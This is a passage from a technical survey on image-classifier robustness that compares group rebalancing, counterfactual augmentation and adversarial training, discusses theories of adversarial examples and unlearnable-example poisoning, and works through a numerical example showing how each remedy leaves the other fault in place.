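| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
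| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Most averages fell, as expected with noisy labels. On the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy put 30 images into one minority group, and only six of them belonged there. But a few results improved, including RR-ClArC's on symmetric Squares, where the inferred labels were almost perfect. These improvements probably reflect chance in choosing the settings. With only two validation images per minority group, one lucky guess moves that group's measured accuracy by 50 points. RR-ClArC has many settings and was affected most.

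Several design choices worked against the older remedies. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, 32 of them in every case except Follicles. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, which left almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, the retraining set had 372 images, of which the network classified 81.6% correctly, and last-layer retraining came second on average and first on the worst group. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender used it to repair one that had already fitted its training data.

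Unlike the other methods, counterfactual distillation used a teacher network trained on a balanced version of the dataset. The teacher judged four edits for each of the 1,000 training and validation images. The method needs no group labels, but it needs 4,000 reliable judgments, which would be a lot of work for a human expert.

Delzer and Bender's version of counterfactual distillation retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5% on the symmetric Squares data, where last-layer retraining with 32 images reached 52.1%. The frozen features must therefore have contained the brightness of the small square, and the difference came from the data used to refit the layer. This is evidence against their suggestion that last-layer retraining failed on Squares partly because changing only the last layer isn't enough when the relevant features are so simple.

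The study is not an independent test of counterfactual distillation. Bender also devised the method, both authors helped write the October 2025 paper about it, and many of the figures in the two papers are identical. The comparison is good evidence that new images can help when a group has only eight images, but weak evidence against last-layer retraining or group DRO where more data are available, as on Waterbirds.

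### Accuracy under attack

None of these results shows how well the networks withstand adversarial perturbations, and a search found no direct measurement of adversarial accuracy after counterfactual augmentation. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) comes close to providing one. On artificial data, it compares networks trained on either counterfactual or adversarial perturbations with networks trained on random noise, but these comparisons use accuracy on clean inputs.

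Chang and colleagues used an attack to make some of their edits. They kept the label and perturbed only the background, in the direction that raised the network's loss, by at least 7.5% of the brightness range per pixel, which is a large perturbation. Training on these images lowered accuracy on Waterbirds with swapped backgrounds from 76.1% to 69.3%, but on the wildlife photographs it helped more with new locations than any other single edit. They did not test whether the resulting networks were harder to attack.

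Counterfactual distillation resembles an attack even more closely, since its generator, SCE, searches for a small change that flips the student's decision, but SCE is designed to avoid adversarial perturbations. It passes each change through the diffusion model to keep the image realistic, and it guides the search with a smoothed copy of the student so that the search doesn't stop at a meaningless flip. If this works as intended, the student never trains on the faint patterns that an attacker would use, so there is no particular reason to expect it to rely on them less.

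## Adversarial training: how it works and what it removes

Adversarial training adds the kind of faint patterns that counterfactual distillation filters out of its edited images. At every training step, it searches for a small perturbation that raises the current network's loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the perturbed image with the correct label.

### A maximum inside a minimum

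Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget. If S contained only the zero perturbation, adversarial training would be ERM. Group DRO also puts a maximum inside a minimum, but takes the maximum over groups of unaltered images rather than over perturbed versions of each image.

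Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With an ℓ∞ budget, one round goes as follows:

1. Start at the image x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute how the loss would change with each colour value of the image (the gradient ∇ₓℓ).
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss: x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓℓ).
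4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the network by an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed image and its true label.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and the loss keeps rising as it increases. The first four steps take it to 108, and the projection holds it there for the other three.

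Step 3 ignores the size of the gradient because ℓ∞ limits the change to each value separately. Under ℓ2, all the values share one limit, so the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it gets too long.

Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the network. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

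To check whether a longer search would find much worse perturbations, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The searches ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. This suggests that PGD finds perturbations nearly as bad as any gradient-based attack could find, although a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist somewhere in the ball. Networks trained against a one-step attack with a large budget overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations it produces and remained vulnerable to PGD.

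### What the two budgets allow

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Changing every value by the full amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single colour value by half the brightness range, 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. So neither budget contains the other, and training a network against one does not cover all the perturbations the other allows.

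### Why weak signals drop out

A simple model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows how the objective affects a feature. The label y is −1 or +1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but many together predict it accurately. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, their sum has a mean of 100y and a standard deviation of 31.6, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, ERM can achieve lower error by relying on the weak ones.

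An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower the average signal of each weak feature from η to η − ε. With ε = 0.2, the signal falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) proves a similar drop for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, from over 99% to under 0.2%.

Adversarial training fits the model to features that the attack has already shifted. A positive weight w on a weak feature then adds w(η − ε) to the average score for the correct label. If ε is larger than η, this term is negative, so the feature lowers the average score, and its random variation also adds noise. A negative weight lowers the score even more, so the best weight is zero. The trained model uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate, with or without an attack.

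In this model, a classifier must give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust. Any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − γ has an adversarial accuracy of at most γ · p / (1 − p) when ε is at least 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. However, this tradeoff depends on which features the attacker can change. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) uses the same model but prevents the attacker from changing some of the weak features. Those features together then act as one robust feature, and adversarial accuracy can exceed 90% even when the attacker can change most of the weak features.

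The cut-off at ε = η is so clean because each feature has its own allowance. In a second model, in which each class is a normal distribution and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, Ilyas and colleagues find a more gradual effect. The classifier weights each direction by the difference between the classes divided by the variance s along that direction. Adversarial training leaves the estimated difference alone but, for budgets below some limit, replaces s with

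s/2 + c + √(c·s + s²/4)

where c grows with the budget. Take c = 0.1. A direction with variance 1 gets an adjusted variance of 1.19 and loses 16% of its weight. One with variance 0.01 gets 0.137 and loses 93%. These low-variance directions are the ones that Goh's formula picks out as fragile.

For deep networks there is only an approximation. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that for a small budget the objective is roughly

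ordinary loss + ε · average of ‖∇ₓℓ‖

The added term penalises a network whose loss changes sharply when the pixels change slightly, whether the pattern responsible is a core or a spurious feature. Xin and colleagues also say that perturbations this small are a poor model of large shifts such as a new background.

### The robustified dataset

If adversarial training works by discarding certain patterns, it should be possible to discard them from the data instead and then train normally. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture x, built a new picture x_r by solving

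minimise over x_r: ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

where g(x) is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer. The search started from an unrelated training picture and ran for 1,000 steps. The result kept the label of x. Whatever the robust network detects in x is therefore also in x_r, while everything else comes from a picture chosen without regard to the label and predicts nothing.

They then trained new networks on these pictures by ERM and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with ℓ2 attacks:

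| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| ERM, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| ERM, robustified pictures, search started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| ERM, same procedure with an ordinary network as g | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In the control, shown in the last row, rebuilding the images through an ordinary network gave no robustness, so the gain in the rows above came from the features the robust network uses rather than from the rebuilding.

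The gain is still far smaller than that from adversarial training, partly because of overfitting and partly because rebuilt images differ from natural ones. At ε = 0.25, adversarial accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt training images, 62.5% on rebuilt test images and about 48% on natural test images.

The effect looks smaller still under a stronger attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* built robustified training sets in largely the same way and tested the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that needs no tuning. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 14.4% under PGD. The paper concludes that the data are not the only source of the weakness. That seems right, because filtering the images removes some fragile evidence, but nothing in ERM stops a network from computing a fragile function of what remains.

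### What are the removed patterns?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes useful evidence. They expect it to lower clean accuracy in most cases and to need more training data, because the network can use less of the information in each image. They don't think the loss of accuracy is inevitable, since they describe distributions on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists and only adversarial training finds it.

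Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack need not exploit any such evidence. He used a modified version of PGD to attack a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each step pushed the network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, on the right answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the network it was designed against 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

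He then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, labelling each picture as the next class. A new network trained on pictures perturbed with ordinary PGD classified 23.7% of normal test pictures correctly. One trained on pictures from the modified attack classified 2.5% correctly, well below chance. It assigned 75.9% to the class after the correct one, so it had learned the visible content and nothing from the perturbations.

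Nakkiran's second example contains no fragile evidence. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand a perturbation of 0.9 on these images. But a ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of them misclassified almost all test images after a perturbation of 0.01, because it had bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. When training was stopped after one epoch, the network was robust.

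If all adversarial examples were bugs of this kind, adversarial training would only smooth out errors in the network and should not reduce clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues, who had allowed for such bugs from the start, replied that other networks learned nothing from attacks that don't transfer to them, as their account predicts. Both sides are right about their own examples. Nakkiran acknowledges that standard PGD finds features but says bugs are plentiful too.

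Another objection is that the patterns are real but narrow. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, using four objectives: ordinary classification, matching two altered copies of a picture, filling in masked patches, and removing noise. A linear classifier on top of each network measured how much the network had learned, as a fraction of what the same objective achieved with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the lowest fractions were 0.67 and 0.13.

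The paper calls non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts" because they serve one training objective. This sense of "shortcut" differs from a rule built on a spurious feature, since non-robust features still predict the label on new test pictures. The result also doesn't show that they are worthless for classification, because a network trained to fill in missing patches would gain little from learning a pattern too faint to affect the picture. The paper predicts that adversarial training with one objective should remove only the patterns useful for that objective, so training with several objectives might protect better, but it does not test this.

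### Features that share directions

The accounts so far concern what is in the pictures. Work on superposition looks at how a network stores it. A layer with n numbers can represent more than n features if each feature is a direction and the directions are allowed to overlap. The network then reads the strength of feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. The sum is interference. It stays small on natural pictures because few features are active at once. An attacker can instead raise many features slightly. If fifty features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading of feature j, although feature j itself has not changed.

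On this account, a feature can be harmless in one network and exploitable in another, depending on how each stores it. Adversarial training should therefore make a network store fewer features or arrange them so that they interfere less. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found both effects in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one.

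Nobody knows the true list of features in a ResNet-18, so the researchers could only measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and got better reconstructions for more robust networks. They treat this as a sign of less superposition because they know of nothing else that would cause it, which is a fairly weak argument.

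*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that interference is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. In an artificial task, networks with as many dimensions as classes withstood all 1,000 attempted attacks, while networks with fewer dimensions were vulnerable. The perturbations that PGD found in the smaller networks closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

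The link is much weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer took only two numbers as input for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it took ten, and ordinary networks use hundreds. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

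They also found that, without any narrow layer, raising weight decay (which works much like an ℓ2 penalty) from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This matters for combining remedies because Group DRO with long training needs a strong ℓ2 penalty to work. That penalty might make the network easier to attack through interference, but the correlation is evidence about how the attacks work, not how often they succeed.

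Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced the need for overlap among the rest. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

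The experiment's design nearly guarantees its outcome. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, or about 1 with these scalings. That is five times the largest value a weak feature can take and about a fifth of a strong feature's typical value. The experiment is best read as a second illustration of the threshold from the simple model above. It also involves no labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature's values are small.

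These views differ most clearly on whether removing the attacked patterns should lower clean accuracy. It shouldn't if the patterns are only bugs, but adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points in the networks of Ilyas and colleagues and by 7.9 points in those of Mądry and colleagues, so it usually removes something useful too. This doesn't settle whether the network lost useful evidence or the capacity to represent it. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ERM could train them well. Gorton and Lewis would expect this if robustness requires giving up superposition and the capacity it provides. Mądry and colleagues instead argue that separating the classes with a safety margin requires a more complicated boundary.

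### Costs and limits

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had layers ten times as wide as the standard version. ERM brought it to 95.2% on clean test pictures. After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 87.3% |
| one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
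| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

These results are from 2017 and give little idea of what the best networks reach now, but they show how much adversarial accuracy depends on the attack, since the same network scores ten points higher against a weak one. In the last row, perturbations made for an ordinary network hardly affected the adversarially trained one, which fits the idea that it no longer uses the same fragile patterns. Perturbations made for another adversarially trained network did much more damage, so the remaining weaknesses are partly shared.

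The inner search makes adversarial training slower than ERM. With seven attack steps, each update requires eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update itself. ERM needs only one, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as long per pass over the data.

Protection also weakens when an attacker exceeds the budget used in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack at that budget, but accuracy fell sharply just beyond 0.3. Some fall is unavoidable, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network also resisted fairly large ℓ2 perturbations from PGD, although it had not been trained against them.

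### Faint shortcuts planted in training data

Adversarial training should be able to remove one kind of shortcut, because it is as faint as an adversarial perturbation. People who publish photographs and don't want others to train on them can create this shortcut by adding a slight pattern to each photograph that indicates its label. A network trained on these "unlearnable examples" learns the pattern and performs badly on ordinary pictures, which lack it.

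The added pattern can itself be a useful feature of another class, as Nakkiran inferred from the relabelling experiment. If an attacker perturbs every cat image towards "deer" but keeps the label "cat", a network trained on those images learns that deer patterns mean "cat". By the original figures, the attacker could make such a network give the wrong label of his choice for 43.7% of ordinary pictures, without changing any training labels.

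*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen ways of planting such patterns. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on eight of the altered datasets. The paper puts the accuracy of networks trained on clean data at 80% to 90%.

| Planted pattern | ERM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| autoregressive noise (AR) | 11.7% | 83.8% |
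| linearly separable patterns (LSP) | 22.7% | 81.2% |
| error-minimising noise (EM) | 18.3% | 69.7% |
| robust error-minimising noise (REM) | 25.8% | 59.1% |
| convolution-based changes (CUDA) | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| one altered pixel (OPS) | 25.3% | 40.3% |
| stable error-minimising noise (SEM) | 15.9% | 32.4% |
| noise and colour shifts (DUNE) | 13.3% | 25.0% |

Adversarial training almost fully repairs the damage from the first two and most of the damage from error-minimising noise. That noise is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation because it lowers the loss, so training does little to make the network learn anything else from the picture. The patterns in the lower rows survive adversarial training for different reasons. REM simulates an attack while choosing the noise, so that the noise still lowers the loss after an adversarial perturbation is added. The one-pixel method changes only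 one pixel in each picture but can change it by far more than an ℓ∞ budget allows.

DUNE, which Wang and colleagues propose, adds noise to each picture and also shifts its red, green and blue channels by amounts that depend on the class. To see which part matters, they tested the components separately:

| Component | ERM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| noise only | 28.6% | 78.9% |
| colour shift only | 32.4% | 42.5% |
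| both | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| both, optimised against five networks at once | 12.5% | 24.4% |

So adversarial training removes the noise but mostly leaves the colour shift. Wang and colleagues explain this by frequency: adversarial training suppresses fine-grained noise, and a colour shift is uniform across the picture. That can't be the full explanation, because an ℓ∞ attacker can cancel a uniform shift as easily as fine noise if the shift is smaller than ε. A simpler possibility is that the shift exceeds ε. Wang and colleagues limit it by measures of visual similarity rather than by a cap on the change to each pixel, so it could look slight and still be that large.

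The effect of adversarial training also depends on the network. With VGG-19, an older design, adversarial training on the SEM data gave 65.0% accuracy, about twice the ResNet-18 figure. Adversarial training is often not the best defence. A method that compresses the training images before ordinary training restored the ResNet-18 to about 81% on the REM, OPS and SEM data. It reached only 28.9% on DUNE, where the best of the seven defences, which cleans the images with a diffusion model, reached 57.5%.

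When there is no effective shortcut to remove, adversarial training only lowers accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, one of the planted patterns (URP) did not work well, and ERM still reached 55.3% accuracy. Adversarial training lowered that to 44.1%. Error-minimising noise cut ERM's accuracy to 2.8%, and adversarial training raised it to 44.0%, almost the same level as with URP.

Balancing groups would not help against these patterns, because every training image carries the pattern for its own label, which leaves no minority group to upweight.

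## Why each kind of remedy leaves the other fault in place

Group balancing and adversarial training have gaps on ordinary data too, and the reason lies in what each method lets vary during training. Group DRO and adversarial training both fit one formula:

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The distribution Q specifies which labelled images occur and how often. 𝒬 is the set of distributions on which the network should do well, and training minimises the loss on the worst of them. If 𝒬 contains only the training data, the formula reduces to ERM.

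### The two sets of distributions

In group DRO, 𝒬 contains every mixture of the groups:

Q = Σ q_g · P_g, with weights q_g ≥ 0 that add up to 1

P_g is the distribution of images in group g. On Waterbirds, changing the mixture of groups can raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to anything up to 100%, but it doesn't alter any image. Sagawa and colleagues used only mixtures of groups, rather than a broader set such as all distributions within some statistical distance of the training data, because broader sets can make training optimize for implausible distributions.

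For adversarial training, Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, describe the set with the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over all ways of moving P onto Q of E[d(x, x′)^p] )^(1/p)

As p grows, the longest moves count for more, and W_∞ is the length of the longest move in the best plan. Staib and Jegelka prove that adversarial training with budget ε minimises the worst loss over all Q with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, with labels fixed. Moving each example to its own worst position within ε gives a distribution in this set. No other distribution in the set can have a higher loss, because no example may move farther than ε.

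With a finite p, the examples share one perturbation budget. Under W_2 with ε = 0.2, an attacker could leave 99 of 100 examples alone and move the last one by 2.0, since 2.0²/100 = 0.2². This attacker is at least as strong as the usual one. On MNIST, the networks that Staib and Jegelka trained against it resisted attack far better than networks trained with ERM, but ordinary adversarial training with an iterated attack did best. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the true worst case.

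Adversarial training does not change the group frequencies as long as no perturbation within ε can turn one background into another. Waterbirds on land therefore make up 1.2% of every distribution in the set it optimizes over. This set and the set of distributions produced by reweighting the groups share only the training distribution.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) similarly distinguish two ways of measuring the distance between distributions. Measures based on relative frequencies, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, suit cases where the possible examples are fixed. A set of distributions defined by Wasserstein distance also includes distributions with examples that are not in the training data.

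Their own method assigns a penalty c(z, z₀) to moving an example from z₀ to z, so some changes can carry a small penalty and others can be ruled out. An infinite penalty on changing the label keeps labels fixed, and one on changing pixels outside a chosen region confines the attacker to that region.

The same device roughly describes a background swap, with no penalty for changing the background by any amount and an infinite penalty for changing the bird. The fit is rough because counterfactual augmentation usually averages the loss over its edited copies instead of searching for the worst one. Edits that flip the label also need a different rule, which lets the label change only when the bird does.

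| Method | How often examples occur | How far examples can move |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | fixed | nowhere |
| group DRO | any mixture of the groups | nowhere |
| adversarial training | fixed | up to ε in any direction |
| background swaps | fixed, apart from the added copies | any distance, but only in the background |

Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, show that nothing in the mathematics forces a choice between changing frequencies and moving examples. They give each training example a position v, which starts at v̂, and a weight w, which starts at 1. Changing them costs

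θ₁ · w · d(v, v̂) + θ₂ · (w · ln w − w + 1), with 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = 1

If θ₁ is infinite, only the examples' weights can change, and if θ₂ is infinite, only their positions can. For values in between, the worst case changes both. Blanchet and colleagues computed this worst case for a linear classifier with 32 training points. The resulting distribution moved points across the boundary and gave more weight to those farthest on the wrong side. Group DRO resembles the first extreme, but its weights vary by group and changing them carries no penalty.

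*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) uses the same kind of cost to test trained models. At one extreme, the test measures sensitivity to shifts between subpopulations, and at the other, sensitivity to corrupted data. There is also a joint training objective that puts the search for perturbations inside the maximum over groups.

Measurements on Waterbirds fit this account. In Chiu and Ma's experiments, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 86.2% but adversarial accuracy only from 0% to 0.6%. Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy to 38.3% but worst-group accuracy only to 75.2%. The adversarial figures are rough, because for some of these networks Chiu and Ma list a higher accuracy under attack for the worst group than for the average, which is impossible if both come from the same network and attack.

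### A worked example

The sets explain why each method leaves the other fault in place. They don't show whether fixing one fault makes the other worse, which depends on the features available. The constructed example below adds a background to the model of strong and weak features in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Its figures come from calculation, not from training a network.

The label y is −1 or +1, equally often. Each "image" consists of 402 numbers:

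- The core feature is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. Its sign gives the right label 84.1% of the time.
- Each of 400 faint features is normally distributed with mean 0.1y and variance 1. One alone is right 54.0% of the time, but the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time.
- The background is +3 or −3 and has the same sign as y in 95% of cases.

The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Given the label, all the features are independent, and there is unlimited training data.

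Training with the usual logistic loss then finds the log-odds of the label, ln[P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)]. A normal feature with mean μy and variance 1 contributes 2μ times its value to this score. The background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 with its own sign. ERM therefore arrives at

score = 2 · core + 0.2 · (sum of faint features) + 2.944 · (sign of background)

For an example with y = +1, the core term averages 2 with a variance of 4, and the faint term averages 8 with a variance of 16. Their sum averages 10 with a standard deviation of √20 = 4.47. ERM's accuracy is Φ(12.944/4.47) = 99.8% in the majority groups and Φ(7.056/4.47) = 94.3% in the minority groups, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

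An attacker lowers the core term by 2 · 0.2 = 0.4 and the faint term by 0.2 · 0.2 · 400 = 16. The attacker can move the background only from 3 to 2.8, so its sign doesn't change. The average scores drop by 16.4, to −3.456 and −9.344, and accuracy falls to 22.0% and 1.8%.

With balanced groups, the background agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The other weights stay the same. Accuracy is Φ(10/4.47) = 98.7% in every group and Φ(−6.4/4.47) = 7.6% under attack. Group DRO leads to the same classifier. This classifier has equal loss in all four groups, and no other classifier has a lower average loss over the balanced groups, so none can have a lower worst-group loss.

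Adversarial training on the original, biased data drops the faint features, because the budget exceeds the size of their means. An attack reduces the core feature's mean from y to 0.8y, which makes its log-odds weight 2 · 0.8 = 1.6. The background keeps its weight:

score = 1.6 · core + 2.944 · (sign of background)

This classifier has the lowest adversarial loss of any classifier, linear or not. The attacker can shift the core feature by 0.2 and each faint feature by 0.1, which erases the faint features. On the resulting data, the formula above gives the exact log-odds, so no classifier has a lower loss there. No other attack raises this classifier's loss further, because it ignores the faint features.

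For y = +1, the core term now averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Clean accuracy is Φ(4.544/1.6) = 99.8% in the majority groups and Φ(−1.344/1.6) = 20.0% in the minority groups. An attack lowers the score by 1.6 · 0.2 = 0.32, which reduces accuracy to 99.6% in the majority groups and 14.9% in the minority groups.

Adversarial training on balanced groups also removes the background and leaves only 1.6 · core. In every group, clean accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1% and adversarial accuracy is Φ(0.8) = 78.8%.

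| Training | Clean, majority | Clean, minority | Attacked, majority | Attacked, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.8% | 94.3% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| balanced groups | 98.7% | 98.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| adversarial training, biased data | 99.8% | 20.0% | 99.6% | 14.9% |
| adversarial training, balanced groups | 84.1% | 84.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

### Why the background gains influence

The background has the same weight, 2.944, under ERM and adversarial training, but adversarial training reduces the contribution of the other features. Under ERM, they contribute 10 on average, so they usually override a misleading background. After adversarial training, they contribute 1.6, and the core feature has to exceed 1.84 to override the background, which happens for only a fifth of minority examples with y = +1.

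Most of the fall in minority accuracy, from 94.3% to 20.0%, comes from losing the faint features. If they had never existed, ERM would use 2 · core plus or minus 2.944 and would have a minority accuracy of 31.8%. Losing them therefore accounts for 62.5 points of the fall, and the smaller weight on the core feature accounts for the remaining 11.8.

Average accuracy does not show this failure. On test data with the same bias as the training data, the adversarially trained classifier scores 95.8% on clean inputs and 95.4% under attack, while ERM scores 99.5% on clean inputs and 21.0% under attack. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that adversarial training gives near-complete robustness and lowers clean accuracy by less than four points.

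Balancing has a smaller side effect in the other direction. It lowers attacked accuracy in the majority groups from 22.0% to 7.6%, because the background was one of the few pieces of evidence the attacker couldn't change. Attacked accuracy in the minority groups rises from 1.8% to 7.6%, because the background there had supported the wrong label.

The combination has by far the highest worst-group accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is 14.6 points lower than with balancing alone. A better algorithm couldn't avoid this drop. With balanced groups, the attack that erases the faint features leaves only a core feature with mean 0.8y, and no classifier can exceed 78.8% accuracy on such data. Any classifier that reaches 78.8% has to predict the label from the sign of the core feature, which is right on 84.1% of clean inputs.

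### Last-layer retraining and edited images

Ideal last-layer retraining gives the balanced row of the table. If an ERM network's frozen features represent the core feature, the faint features and the background separately, fitting a new linear layer to plenty of balanced, unperturbed data gives weights of 2 for the core feature, 0.2 for the faint features and 0 for the background. The faint features keep their full weight, so the network remains as easy to attack as one trained on balanced groups from the start. If the frozen features came from an adversarially trained network that had dropped the faint ones, the new layer could use only the core feature, giving the last row of the table.

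Ideal background swapping also gives the balanced row. If every image gets a copy with the opposite background and the same label, each background appears equally often with both labels. The copy keeps the core and faint features, so their weights don't change. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) discusses last-layer retraining on balanced data as another remedy for the same fault. In this idealised case, the two remedies lead to the same classifier.

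The effect of replacing the bird depends on whether its faint features change too. If the editor pastes in a real sparrow, the sparrow's faint features come with it and remain predictive. Only the background appears equally often with both labels, so the accuracies are again those in the balanced row. If the edit instead reverses the core feature and flips the label but leaves the faint features as they were, the faint features also appear equally often with both labels, and training gives them no weight. The classifier then uses only the core feature and reaches the accuracies in the last row without training on an attack.

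Joshi and He warn about incomplete edits like this one, but here the evidence the edit removes happens to be what the attacker exploits. The calculation assumes an edit precise enough to leave 400 faint features untouched, but real image generators probably alter many of them.

### What the result depends on

The large fall in minority accuracy requires a background too strong for the attacker to reverse, a fairly weak core feature, and faint features that carry much of the valid evidence. When adversarial training drops the faint features but keeps the background, its clean accuracy in the minority groups is

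Φ( μ − ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2(μ − ε)) )

where μ is the size of the core feature's mean and p is the share of examples in which the background agrees with the label. The next table changes one or two parts of the example at a time and gives minority accuracy throughout:

| Change | ERM, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.3% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
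| background agrees in 75% of cases | 97.7% | 62.3% | 54.5% |
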